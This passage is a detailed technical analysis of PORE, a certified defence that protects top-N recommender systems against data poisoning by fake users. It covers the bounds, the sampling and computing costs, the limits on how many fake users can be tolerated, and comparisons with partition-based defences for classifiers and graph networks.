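In PORE, only clean and contaminated groups that include the user matter, because groups without the user produce no votes. The attack multiplies the probability of every clean group by the same factor q, and raises the probability of each contaminated group from zero to a positive value. In the worst case for a good item, all its known votes are in clean groups and it gets none in contaminated ones, so its share falls to q × p. The worst case for a rival is that it gets all the votes in contaminated groups, which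 don't use up any of its known share because those groups didn't exist before the attack. Its known votes then go to the clean groups, and the total is the upper limit derived above.

The standard lemma deals with one yes-or-no function, such as whether a base recommender votes for a particular film. Jia and colleagues extend it to several functions so that they can bound several rivals jointly. A base recommender votes for at most N′ items, so the number of votes it gives to any c rivals, divided by N′, is between 0 and 1. The usual argument then applies to this quotient as a single function that can take fractional values.

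Most of this method comes from *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022), which certifies programs that name several objects in a picture. Like the image classifier of Cohen and colleagues, MultiGuard takes a vote over many noisy copies of a picture, but it returns the k labels with the most votes instead of only one. Its certified intersection size is defined as in PORE, except that correct labels replace the reference items and a limited change to the picture replaces the fake users.

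MultiGuard relies more on the lemma because any noisy picture could have come from either the original or the attacked version, with different probabilities. This means no votes can be counted as unaffected by the attack. The worst case depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which varies continuously.

*MultiGuard* also measures how much the joint calculation contributes. On a set of photographs covering 20 kinds of object, with lists of three labels, the joint calculation raised the certified share of listed labels that are correct from 23.6% to 31.3%. It raised the certified share of correct labels that appear on the list from 48.8% to 66.4%.

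These gains don't carry over directly to PORE, because MultiGuard jointly bounds both the correct labels and their rivals. With noisy pictures, an attacker may be able to remove one of two correct labels but not both. In PORE, every good item keeps at least the same fraction q of its original share, and an attacker can reduce all of them to this minimum at once. The joint limit for a group of good items would be q times their average share, which is never more than q times the largest share. PORE therefore considers only the rivals jointly.

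### How tight the theorem is

The theorem can be loose in two ways. The inequality might fail to rule out attacks that are impossible, or it might allow for base recommenders that behave far worse than real ones.

The first kind of looseness is negligible if the operator knows the vote shares exactly. Suppose the condition fails for some r. The contaminated groups then have enough votes to bring w rivals level with the r-th reference item. PORE makes no assumptions about the base algorithm, so it could be one that votes normally on clean groups and casts exactly these votes on contaminated ones. With that algorithm, the attack would push the reference item off the list or at least create a tie. When N′ is larger than 1, the groups can rotate their votes so that no group votes for the same rival twice. Apart from ties and rounding, no better certificate is possible without further assumptions.

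Jia and colleagues do not include a tightness proof for PORE, but related certificates have one. For pictures with random noise, Jia and colleagues prove that their limit on keeping one label in the top k is exact. The method closest to PORE shows a classifier only a random selection of a picture's pixels. *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this method's certified number of altered pixels cannot be raised by more than one. The result is only almost tight because the possible selections of pixels are discrete, so the regions in the proof cannot always have exactly the required size.

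PORE's theorem has an upper limit on the e it can certify, however the base recommenders vote. In the operator's best case, every base recommender that can vote for the user chooses the same good item, giving that item a share of s/n and every rival zero. With N′ = 1, an attacker needs a total share of N × s/n to raise N rivals to the same share, so a certificate is possible only if σ is less than N × s/n.

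For top-10 lists on MovieLens-100k with groups of 200, this allows at most 10 fake users. Groups of 100 would allow 21, but each base recommender would have less data to learn from. On MovieLens-1M with groups of 500, the limit is 27. A certificate with these settings could not cover the attack with 60 fake users in the first section, even if all the base recommenders agreed. Covering it would require groups of fewer than about 240 users and nearly unanimous votes.

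The second kind of looseness may be much larger. In the worst case, a single fake user among 200 people can dictate what the base recommender suggests to everyone else in the group. A real item-based recommender also learns from the other 199 rows, so a fake user would often fail to put the desired film at the top. The theorem's guarantee is no stronger for such a recommender, because it has to hold for every possible algorithm.

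A certificate could be stronger if it used knowledge of the algorithm. Lee and colleagues do this for decision trees, whose simple structure rules out some of the worst cases that a general proof must allow. Jia and colleagues suggest doing the same for PORE, but the proof would then apply only to the chosen algorithm. They also suggest limiting how many items each fake user can rate, which would keep the proof independent of the algorithm.

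## Estimating the votes and the cost of computing them

PORE's theorem uses upper and lower bounds on the vote shares because nobody can compute the exact shares. PORE estimates these bounds from a random sample of T base recommenders. A larger sample gives tighter bounds and stronger certificates, but it requires training more recommenders.

### From vote counts to limits

Each group is an independent random draw, so the number of votes an item receives for a given user follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in T tosses of a biased coin. Jia and colleagues convert this count into limits on the vote share with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard technique from 1934. The lower limit is the share at which a count this high or higher would have a small probability, δ, and the upper limit is the share at which a count this low or lower would have the same probability.

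The theorem needs a lower limit for each reference item and an upper limit for every other item. If an item has t votes, the limits are

- lower limit = B(δ; t, T − t + 1)
- upper limit = B(1 − δ; t + 1, T − t)

where B(x; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability x. The paper prints the upper limit with the parameters of the lower one. This is probably a slip, because that version has no value for an item without votes.

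A certificate uses many limits, any of which could be wrong, so PORE uses the Bonferroni correction to divide the permitted error among them. With m items and n users there are n × m limits, so PORE sets δ = α/(nm). All the limits for one user then hold with probability at least 1 − α/n, and all the limits for all users with probability at least 1 − α. Nothing after this step is random, so a certificate can be wrong only if a limit is wrong. This proves the paper's second theorem, that the probability of an incorrect r for at least one user is at most α. The argument holds even if the errors are dependent, which matters because all users share the same T base recommenders and one unlucky sample could affect many users.

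On MovieLens-100k there are about 1.6 million limits, so with α = 0.001 each may fail with a probability of only 6.3 × 10^−10. For an item with 2,000 votes out of 100,000, this correction only about doubles the width of the interval. The limits would be 1.87% and 2.14% if each could fail with probability 0.001, and the corrected limits are 1.74% and 2.28%. Raising α to 0.01, the value that Lai and colleagues use, narrows the corrected interval by only about 6%, which fits the finding of Jia and colleagues that their results barely depend on α once it is small.

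Finally, PORE finds the largest r that passes the theorem's test. As r rises, the reference item gets weaker and the attacker needs to promote fewer rival items, so the test only gets harder to pass. PORE can therefore use binary search, which halves the range of possible values with each test and takes about five tests per user for a top-10 list. The limits don't depend on e, the number of fake users, so one set of votes gives r for every e without further training.

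### What a larger sample buys

The effect of T is easiest to see for an item without votes. If the item's true share is p, the chance that all T base recommenders ignore it is (1 − p)^T. Setting this equal to δ gives the upper limit on p, 1 − δ^(1/T). For MovieLens-100k, the limit is about 0.0002 with T = 100,000 and about 0.021 with T = 1,000. The highest share any item can reach on this dataset is 0.212, so with T = 1,000 the theorem uses about a tenth of the maximum as the share of every film without votes.

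For items with many votes, the width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of T, the number of base recommenders, so halving the width takes four times as many base recommenders.

The worked example from the previous section shows how this affects a certificate. It has three test items, with shares of 0.060, 0.040 and 0.020, and groups of 200 users. If every count equals its expected value, the certified r is as follows.

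| Fake users | Exact shares | T = 100,000 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 100,000 base recommenders, sampling error reduces the number of certified items by one in two of the five rows. With 1,000, nothing can be certified, even with no fake users, because the strongest test item's lower limit is 0.025, which is below the upper limit of 0.027 for the weakest of its ten rivals, an item with two votes.

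Some of this loss is avoidable. Jia and colleagues cap the rivals' combined share at N′ minus the lower limits of the reference items, because each base recommender casts at most N′ votes. But one user's shares add up to at most N′ × s/n, which is 0.212 in the example instead of 1. With the smaller cap, 1,000 base recommenders would certify one item against one fake user, and 10,000 would certify two items against two fake users and one against four. The smaller cap needs no extra training, but with 100,000 base recommenders it makes no difference in this example, because the individual limits are already tight enough.

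### The computing bill

Training T base recommenders on s users each processes T × s rows, whereas training an ordinary recommender processes n. If training time is proportional to the number of users, PORE takes about T × s/n times as long to train as a single ordinary recommender. An average user is also included in T × s/n groups, so that many votes are cast for that user when N′ = 1.

| Dataset | Users (n) | Group size (s) | Base recommenders (T) | Cost relative to training once |
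|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 943 | 200 | 100,000 | about 21,000 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 500 | 100,000 | about 8,300 |
| MovieLens-10M | roughly 70,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | about 71 |

Adding one vote per user takes roughly as much computation as one full training run. Smaller groups reduce the computation needed to train each base recommender, but they also include each user less often, so the computation per vote stays the same.

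Jia and colleagues report that training time rises linearly with both s and T, which supports the assumption behind this estimate. The item-based version is faster than the BPR version. The base recommenders do not depend on each other, so an operator can train them in parallel. If one ordinary training run takes a minute, the MovieLens-100k certificate takes about 15 days on one machine or three and a half hours on a hundred. A commercial platform whose recommender takes hours to train would need far more computing time.

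On MovieLens-10M, Jia and colleagues reduced T to 1,000 because each base recommender took more computation to train, and they tested only the item-based version. With about 71 votes per user, the limits are very loose. By the standard formulas, a film without votes has an upper limit of about 0.027, and a film that all 71 base recommenders chose has a lower limit of about 0.0275. That lower limit is almost exactly what the theorem requires for a place in the top ten with one fake user, so even a unanimous choice would be borderline.

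The published guarantees for MovieLens-10M are nevertheless above zero, and the paper doesn't explain how its calculation treats films without votes. The smaller cap would remove the difficulty, because the rivals' combined share could then be at most 0.044 and the unanimous film would need a lower limit of only about 0.005. So guarantees at T = 1,000 are possible in principle, but the published procedure, read literally, does not seem to produce them.

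Lai and colleagues' method, which randomly deletes users and ratings, requires a similar amount of computation. They also used 100,000 samples for their recommender experiment, and they name the computing load as the drawback of the whole family of methods. In their poisoning tests on graph neural networks, where every sample requires training a network, they used only 1,000.

### Keeping certificates up to date

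The computation must be repeated whenever ratings change, because a certificate applies to only one rating matrix. Reusing the unaffected base recommenders saves little work. On MovieLens-100k, one user rating one more film changes the training data of 21% of the base recommenders. If ten users each do so, about 91% need retraining. On MovieLens-1M, the figures are 8% and 58%. After an ordinary day on a busy platform, practically every base recommender would need retraining.

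Serving recommendations takes little computation as long as the users and their ratings stay the same, because the operator can count the votes once, store each user's list and discard the models. When a user rates a new film, however, updating that user's list requires new votes from thousands of base recommenders. A new user belongs to no group and has no votes until the operator draws new groups.

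A platform could perhaps compute certificates once a week and use a much smaller ensemble for daily recommendations. The certificates would serve as a check of the method on last week's data, but they would not cover the daily lists, which come from different ratings and a different sample.

### Disjoint groups, as used for classifiers

For classifiers, the partition method of Levine and Feizi, described earlier, takes much less computation because its k models together process the training data only once. One bad example can change only one of the k votes, and there is no sampling error.

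The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example, since otherwise an attacker could move other examples to different parts by adding one. Levine and Feizi also sort the data in each part before training, so that the order of the examples cannot affect the result.

Training all the parts takes longer in total than training one model if each part has a fixed overhead. On the MNIST digits, 1,200 parts took about 0.33 minutes each, or 6.6 hours in total on one graphics processor, and 3,000 parts took 13.5 hours. Wang and Feizi (2023) show in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that using smaller models can bring the total below the time for one full-size model. They made each network narrower as the number of parts grew, and trained on 1.28 million photographs. One full-size network took 5.3 hours, while 16 narrow ones took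 2.9 hours in total. Prediction was slower, at 78 to 119 seconds for 50,000 pictures compared with about 14 seconds. With 16 parts, though, no prediction can be safe against more than eight bad examples, since the limit is half the number of parts.

More parts raise this limit but leave each model with less data. With 50 parts, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 parts, accuracy fell from 70% to 56%, and they could certify half of the pictures against only five changes. The models were so weak that the winning label's lead, as a share of the votes, shrank faster than the number of votes grew.

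Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) ease this problem in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* by cutting the data into smaller pieces and combining copies of them into larger, overlapping training sets. This raised the share of test pictures with a certificate by up to 4.8 percentage points at the same accuracy. Each example enters several training sets, so the method saves less computing time.

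### Letting every group vote on every user

With disjoint groups, each PORE user would get votes from only one base recommender. A possible solution is to copy a user's ratings into every group's model when it votes on that user. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the theory for classifiers. Only data that an attacker may have changed has to be split among the models, and every model can use all the data known to be clean. A certificate for one user already assumes that this user's own ratings are genuine, so they can count as clean for that certificate. The operator must use the copied ratings only for that user's recommendations. Otherwise, a fake user's ratings would also reach every model and could affect other users' recommendations.

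With item-based recommendation, the operator only has to apply each group's film similarities to the user's ratings. For BPR, the operator could keep each group's item parameters fixed and fit only the user's parameters. Even retraining all the groups once for each user would take about as much computation as n ordinary training runs (943 for MovieLens-100k and 6,040 for MovieLens-1M), which is still less than PORE needs.

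The guarantee for lists would follow from the same kind of counting as before. Suppose an operator divides the users in MovieLens-1M into 12 groups of about 500, each group votes for one film, and all 12 choose the same good film. Ten fake users can control at most ten groups, so the good film keeps at least two votes. The attacker's ten votes, spread over ten rivals, are too few to push it off a top-10 list. An eleventh fake user could leave the film with one vote, and ten rivals could then tie with it.

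| | PORE | 12 disjoint groups |
|---|---|---|
| Users per group | 500 | about 503 |
| Cost relative to training once | about 8,300 | about 1 |
| Most fake users any certificate could cover | 27 | 10 |
| Probability that all certificates hold | at least 99.9% | 100% |
| Covers the removal of users | no | yes |

The comparison makes the disjoint design look better than it is in one way. Twelve votes are too few to rank ten films, so each group would have to vote for several. If each votes for ten, the attacker can raise ten rival films at once, and the maximum number of fake users the design can withstand falls from ten to five. More groups would help with both problems. Sixty groups of about 100 users could in the best case protect a film against 54 fake users with one vote per group. But each group would have only about three ratings per film, too few to compare most pairs of films.

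Gosch and colleagues show how badly models can perform when each has so little data. On a network of scientific papers in which only some have a subject label, dividing the labels among 80 models reduced accuracy from 79% to about 40%. Dividing the links between papers into more than 50 parts left almost no links in any part. They address this by having each model predict the missing labels and links and add them to its data before the final training. A recommender could try something similar by filling in likely ratings.

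Sharing more clean data is another option, and results for classifiers suggest that it works well. When Levine and Feizi assumed that an attacker could change labels but not pictures, every model could learn from all the pictures, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts rose from 45% to 89%. A platform might treat long-standing, verified customers as clean, share their rows with every group, and divide only the newer accounts. The guarantee would then fail if an attacker took over one of the verified accounts.

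The closest existing method to a partition-based recommender certificate is probably the one in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025). It classifies the nodes of a network, and an attacker can add nodes with any number of links, much as a fake user can rate any number of films. Every subnetwork contains all the nodes, but each node's outgoing links go to only one subnetwork, so an added node can change only that subnetwork's vote. With 50 subnetworks, the method tolerates up to 25 added nodes, and accuracy fell by at most five percentage points. It also certified more nodes than the method of Lai and colleagues. Training can take up to 50 times as much computation as ordinary training because each subnetwork keeps all the nodes. Li and colleagues cite PORE but do not test a recommender, and no partition-based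 certificate for recommenders appears to have been published.

Such a certificate could also correct for PORE's averages being too pessimistic, since they let the attacker choose different ratings against each user. When the groups are disjoint, an attacker who controls five groups controls the same five for every user. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses this to calculate the smallest share of many predictions that can survive a single attack, and the same calculation should work for users.

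Researchers have already built recommenders from disjoint groups so that they can delete a person's data on request by retraining only the affected group. *On the Effectiveness of Unlearning in Session-Based Recommendation* (2023) confirms the trade-off, reporting that more groups reduce the retraining needed for deletion but make recommendations worse. In *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (2024), recommendation quality stays fairly stable at first as the groups shrink, then drops.

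These systems would need changes before they could support a certificate. A baseline in *Obliviate* (2026) divides users at random into four groups but averages the groups' scores, so one contaminated group could outweigh the other three. RecEraser, which *Recommendation Unlearning via Matrix Correction* (2023) describes, groups similar users or items to preserve more of the patterns that collaborative filtering needs. Grouping by similarity breaks the rule that a user's group must not depend on anyone else's data. A few fake users could change which genuine users count as similar and alter many groups at once.

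## How many fake users can be tolerated

In published tests, PORE's certificates cover a few fake users but weaken quickly as their number grows. Much of the loss comes from base recommenders disagreeing about what a user will like. Even when they all agree, the theorem sets an upper limit on what any certificate can cover.

### Quality without an attack

Jia and colleagues ran most of their experiments on MovieLens-100k and MovieLens-1M. They usually used item-based recommendation as the base algorithm because it scales well. They also tried BPR, which had outperformed more complex algorithms in benchmarks that Microsoft released. The table compares a single recommender trained on all users with a PORE ensemble that uses the same algorithm.

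| Dataset | Algorithm | Precision@10, single | Precision@10, ensemble | Recall@10, single | Recall@10, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | Item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.176 | 0.178 |
| MovieLens-100k | BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.182 | 0.173 |
| MovieLens-1M | Item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 | 0.118 | 0.119 |

Voting lowers average precision little or not at all, and with BPR on MovieLens-1M it raises precision by 12%. A likely reason is that combining many models cancels some of the noise in each.

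The recall figures are less favourable. With BPR on MovieLens-100k, the ensemble found slightly more held-out films in total, but average recall fell. A hit adds more to recall when a user has few held-out films, so the ensemble must have lost hits among users who rate few films and gained them among users who rate many. On MovieLens-1M, precision rose by 12% and recall by only 1%, which suggests the same shift. Operators should therefore check separately how well the ensemble serves users who rate few films.

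These accuracy figures come from groups of 300 and 1,000 users, whereas the certificates use groups of 200 and 500 by default. Jia and colleagues report similar precision for different group sizes, so the comparison probably holds at the defaults too. Group size has a larger effect on the guarantee. At the sizes in the table, a certificate could cover at most 6 fake users on MovieLens-100k and 13 on MovieLens-1M, compared with 10 and 27 at the default sizes.

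### Certified precision under attack

Jia and colleagues plot their certified results against the number of fake users. The graphs show ordinary precision at zero fake users and certified precision from one onwards. The drop from zero to one fake user therefore includes loss from sampling error, which would lower certified precision even without an attack.

Lai and colleagues reran PORE on MovieLens-100k and reported exact numbers. Its precision@10 was 0.203 without an attack, and its certified precision@10 was 0.056 with three fake users and 0.015 with ten. The 0.203 is lower than the 0.333 in the table mainly because the rerun held out 15% of each user's ratings instead of 25%, which left fewer films to find.

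A certified precision of 0.056 means that the average user has 0.56 guaranteed films in a list of ten. With ten fake users, the average is 0.15, so at most 15% of users have at least one guaranteed film. The rerun also used the best settings for each number of fake users. An operator has to fix the settings in advance, so they would do no better than these figures for any number of fake users, and probably worse for some.

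### A ceiling that applies even when every vote agrees

Disagreement among the base recommenders and the theorem's ceiling both contribute to this decline. Jia and colleagues do not state a formula for the ceiling, but one that covers any number of guaranteed items follows from their theorem.

After an attack, the share of the groups containing the user that are still clean is

q_u = C(n − 1, s − 1) / C(n + e − 1, s − 1)

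The user takes one place in the group. The formula divides the number of ways to fill the other s − 1 places with genuine users by the number of ways to fill them with any accounts, genuine or fake. The result is close to (1 − s/n)^e, because each fake user is left out of a group with a probability of about 1 − s/n.

Let each base recommender cast one vote (N′ = 1), and suppose the operator wants to guarantee r good items. The best case is that all the clean groups vote for these r items and divide their votes evenly. Each good item then has q_u/r of the user's votes. The attacker controls the remaining 1 − q_u and must bring N − r + 1 rivals up to the same level. The attack fails if

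1 − q_u < (N − r + 1) × q_u / r

which simplifies to

r < (N + 1) × q_u

Elections with several seats have the same threshold, known as the Droop quota. If each voter has one vote and there are ten seats, a party with more than three elevenths of the votes can secure three seats by spreading its votes evenly over three candidates. In the recommender system, the clean groups correspond to the party and the places on the list correspond to the seats.

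Solving for the number of fake users gives

e < ln((N + 1)/r) / −ln(1 − s/n)

This version uses the approximation for q_u and slightly understates the limit. The five-item example from the first section, with four genuine users and groups of two, is a check on the exact version. User u3 belongs to three clean groups, and each fake user adds one contaminated group that includes u3. If the three clean groups all vote for the same item, two fake users can produce only two votes against it, and a third creates a tie. The exact condition with N = 1 and r = 1 also allows two fake users. The approximate formula is too strict for a matrix this small, but the two versions give the same whole numbers for the MovieLens datasets at their default settings.

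The next table lists the maximum number of fake users that any certificate for a top-10 list could cover at the default group sizes, including when each base recommender votes for ten items.

| Items guaranteed (r) | MovieLens-100k, N′ = 1 | MovieLens-100k, N′ = 10 | MovieLens-1M, N′ = 1 | MovieLens-1M, N′ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 27 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
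| 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

At the default settings on MovieLens-100k, PORE can guarantee at most eight items in a user's list against a single fake user, so it can never guarantee that the whole list will survive.

Real certificates fall well short of these limits. With three fake users, the ceiling at the default group size is five guaranteed items out of ten, but the rerun averaged about half an item. Better agreement among the base recommenders could improve the certificates a great deal at small attack sizes. At ten fake users, the default setting leaves almost no room for improvement, because guaranteeing even one item requires nearly unanimous votes.

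### How the settings change the results

The number of votes per base recommender, N′, has the clearest effect. Jia and colleagues found that a smaller N′ gave lower certified values with one fake user, but the values reached zero only at a larger number of fake users. They therefore made N′ = 1 the default.

The ceiling explains both findings. When each base recommender votes for ten items, ten good items can each get a vote from every clean group, and ten rivals can each get a vote from every contaminated group. In the best case, the whole list is safe while more than half of the user's groups are clean, and no item is safe once half or fewer are. When each base recommender votes for only one item, the good items split the clean votes, so it is harder to guarantee many of them. But the rivals also split the attacker's votes, so a single popular item can stay on the list with only a tenth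 of the groups clean. An operator who expects one or two fake accounts may therefore get stronger certificates from a larger N′.

The length of the final list, N, involves a similar trade-off. Shorter lists have higher precision without an attack, but their certified precision falls faster as fake users join. Certified recall rises with N because a longer list has room for more of the user's held-out items, and because an attacker must promote more rival items to push one of them out. On MovieLens-100k with the default group size, one item could be safe against at most 2 fake users when N is 1, 7 when N is 5, 10 when N is 10 and 12 when N is 20. Longer lists help precision much less, since half the list could be safe against at most 3 fake users whether N is 10 or 20.

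Larger groups gave higher certified values against very few fake users, but those values fell faster as the number of fake users grew. Larger groups probably had the early advantage because base recommenders with more data are likely to agree more often, and because each user belongs to more groups, which makes the estimates of the vote shares relatively more precise.

Using item-based recommendation or BPR made little difference to the certificates, except that BPR had higher certified precision on MovieLens-1M. BPR was also well ahead on that dataset without an attack, so its base recommenders probably concentrated their votes on more of the right films.

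Jia and colleagues also tried drawing each group with replacement, so the same user could appear more than once. The certified F1 scores on MovieLens-100k were comparable. This is unsurprising, since 200 draws from 943 users contain about 180 different users on average, so this amounts to using slightly smaller groups.

### The comparison with bagging

PORE substantially outperformed the item-by-item baseline that Jia and colleagues adapted from bagging. They compared the methods on the two smaller datasets, using item-based recommendation and N′ = 1.

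The PORE paper reports that the baseline's certified values "also" fell to zero at one fake user on MovieLens-10M, and the word "also" suggests the same result on the smaller datasets. As explained earlier, these zeros probably come from the baseline's formula, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much PORE gains by considering rivals jointly.

The ceiling is a fairer measure of that gain. Suppose the baseline still compared items one at a time but counted only the groups that contain the user. A unanimous choice would then be safe as long as most of those groups were clean, which allows up to 2 fake users on MovieLens-100k and 8 on MovieLens-1M. Considering the rival items jointly raises these limits to 10 and 27. This is a real improvement, but only by a factor of three to five, whereas the published comparison uses a baseline that certifies nothing.

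### Why a larger platform does not help by itself

The ceiling on fake users depends on s/n, the group size as a fraction of all users. If an operator keeps this fraction the same as the platform grows, the ceiling does not change. When each group contains one twelfth of all users, the ceiling for a top-10 list is 27 fake users, whether the platform has 6,000 users or 100 million.

The settings in the experiments come close to this pattern, because Jia and colleagues used larger groups on larger datasets.

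| Dataset | Users (n) | Group size (s) | s/n | Most fake users any certificate could cover | As a share of genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 943 | 200 | 21% | 10 | 1.1% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 500 | 8.3% | 27 | 0.45% |
| MovieLens-10M | roughly 70,000 | 5,000 | 7.1% | 32 | 0.05% |

The largest dataset has more than seventy times as many users as the smallest, but its ceiling is only about three times as high. The last row also does not account for sampling error, which is severe on MovieLens-10M.

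When groups are a small fraction of the platform, the largest tolerable number of fake users, as a share of genuine users, is approximately

ln((N + 1)/r) / s

The number of fake users that can be tolerated, as a share of genuine users, does not depend on the size of the platform. For a top-10 list with one guaranteed item, this share is about 2.4/s, where s is the number of users in each group. Tolerating fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones therefore requires groups of fewer than about 240. Guaranteeing five items against the same number of fake users requires groups of fewer than about 80.

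At the default settings used by Jia and colleagues, the guarantee is always empty above roughly 1% fake users on MovieLens-100k and 0.5% on MovieLens-1M. They acknowledge that it may become empty when a large fraction of the users are fake, but their example of 49% makes the limitation sound more remote than it is. For the method to guarantee anything when 49% of all accounts are fake, each group could have at most four users.

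A large platform could keep its groups small and train more of them without using more total computation than one ordinary training run. But a base recommender with 240 users learns only from those users, however many the platform has. At MovieLens-1M's rate of about 125 training ratings per person, a group that size contains about 30,000 ratings. In a shop with a million products, at least 97% of the products would have no rating in a given group. Item-based recommendation cannot vote for a product that nobody in the group has rated, so popular products would get most of the votes and most of the protection.

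### Whether every defence faces this trade-off

There are reasons to think the trade-off is unavoidable in classification. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learning method needs k clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about 1/k of the training data being bad, up to a constant factor. Their attacker can remove examples as well as insert them.

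The reasoning resembles the counting behind PORE. If 1/k of the data is bad, a random sample of k examples contains one bad example on average, so a method that needs k clean examples rarely gets them. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simplified tasks. In one, each of k clusters has its own label, and a learner has to work out which label belongs to which cluster. This takes a number of clean examples proportional to k, and an attacker can defeat any method by changing a fraction of the data proportional to 1/k.

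Nobody has shown that the conjecture extends to recommendation. If it does, and s is about the size of the smallest group of users that can produce good recommendations, then PORE's limit of 2.4/s has the best possible form, and a better voting method could improve only the constant 2.4.

Progress would then have to come from base algorithms that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on the partition method for classifiers described earlier. Adding altered copies of the images to the training data doubled the method's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a traffic-sign dataset, without reducing accuracy. For MovieLens-100k, a base recommender that worked as well with 50 users as current ones do with 200 would raise PORE's limit from 10 fake users to 46. Starting from a model already trained on information about films, such as their descriptions, might achieve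 this.

### Whether a better proof could raise the numbers

Jia and colleagues' proof that bagging's certificate cannot be improved requires that the limits on the vote shares can be reached at the same time. The winner's lower limit and the runner-up's upper limit must not add up to more than all the votes, and the other labels must be able to absorb the remaining votes.

PORE does not prove that its bound is tight, but the earlier argument from a contrived base algorithm shows that it nearly is when the vote shares are exact. The same argument shows that the ceiling on the number of fake users applies to any proof about this voting scheme that holds for all base algorithms.

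PORE can be looser when the shares are estimated, because its limits may not all be achievable at once. The smaller cap on the rivals' combined share, described in the previous section, would remove most of this looseness.

PORE's averages may overestimate the attacker because they allow a different set of fake ratings against each user. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) similarly criticizes applying the lethal dose conjecture's reasoning to attacks on a whole population.

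Counting votes alone cannot correct this overestimate for PORE. A contrived base algorithm could detect a fake row in its group and give each user in that group the worst possible recommendation. One set of fake ratings would then produce the worst case for every user at once. A better average for PORE would have to use some property of the real base algorithm.

Knowledge of the algorithm might contribute to a proof, but the proof would have to account for details such as how the algorithm combines similarities. In item-based recommendation, for example, if 60 of 200 genuine users have given a popular film typical scores and none has rated an obscure film, a fake user who gives both films the top score raises the cosine similarity between them from zero to only about 0.17, because the 60 genuine ratings dilute the fake one. An algorithm that ranks films by adding up similarities multiplied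 by ratings would raise the obscure film's score only a little for each similarity this low. But many versions divide by the total similarity, and then even a low similarity can produce a high predicted score.

With five fake users on MovieLens-100k at the default group size, 31% of a user's groups contain no fake users, 41% contain exactly one and 28% contain more. The current theorem assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every group containing a fake user, or 69% of the votes. If a proof could show that one fake user in a group of 200 cannot change the group's vote, the attacker would control only 28%. In the best case, the number of guaranteed items would rise from three to seven.

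However, some apparent advantages of specialised proofs may come from the efficiency of the algorithm rather than from the proof. Earlier certificates for classifiers that label an example by its nearest neighbours gave much stronger guarantees than partition voting. Wang and colleagues used the same idea as a base learner for partition voting and got comparable robustness from the general proof. For recommenders, more efficient base algorithms would be worth trying before anyone develops a special proof for each one.

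### Keeping a promoted item off the list

A shop may worry more about a seller who buys accounts to promote one product than about a general loss of precision. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) describes a typical attack, in which each fake user gives the target item a high score and rates a limited number of carefully chosen other items. The attacker tries to maximise the target's hit ratio among genuine users.

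Jia and colleagues leave certificates against promotion attacks for future work, but their theorem already gives a crude one. Let the reference set contain every item except the target, and require r = N. If all ten recommended items are in the reference set, the target cannot be one of them.

With these choices there is only one rival, so the test reduces to

vote share of the tenth-strongest other item > vote share of the target + σ

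On MovieLens-100k with the default settings, one fake user makes σ 0.057. The vote shares for one user add up to at most 0.212, so the tenth-highest share is at most 0.021. Because this is less than σ, the test fails for every user and every target item, even one with no genuine ratings, and the upper limit on the hit ratio is 100%.

On MovieLens-1M, σ is 0.0075 for one fake user, and ten items can have at most 0.0083 each. A certificate is therefore possible only if the votes are spread almost perfectly evenly over ten films, which is unlikely with real votes. With two fake users, no certificate is possible.

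The theorem is so weak here because the attacker no longer has to divide the available votes among several rival products and can put them all on one.

Giving each base recommender more votes would raise the ceiling. With N′ = 10, all ten leading items can have the maximum share, while a contaminated group can still give the target only one vote. The ceiling is then 2 fake users on MovieLens-100k and 8 on MovieLens-1M, again assuming unanimous votes. If, for a user on MovieLens-1M, the tenth item appeared in only half of the base recommenders' lists and the target in almost none, the certificate would cover 4 fake users.

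An operator would therefore have to decide which threat matters more, since a small N′ protects a few good items against more fake users, while a large N′ protects better against promotion. The same ensemble can't use both settings for one list, because N′ also determines which items the user sees.

With a suitable N′, the operator could combine the individual certificates into a limit for the whole platform. If 90% of users had a certificate against a target, no attack within the budget could get it recommended to more than the remaining 10%, including everyone who would have seen it anyway. Testing another target needs no further training, but the confidence limits would have to cover errors in both directions for every item.

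In the MovieLens-1M test by Xie and colleagues, 60 fake users only slightly increased their target films' exposure. At the default settings, however, PORE cannot rule out that an attack of that size could put a target film on every user's list.

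## Certificates that limit how many ratings each fake user gives

Lai and colleagues assume that each fake user gives at most τ ratings, which rules out PORE's least realistic attacker, the fake user who rates every film. Their method, node-aware bi-smoothing (December 2023), randomly deletes both whole users and individual ratings, so a fake user with few ratings sometimes loses all of them. The cap on ratings helps only when the method deletes most of the data, and the gain was modest in the one published test on a recommender.

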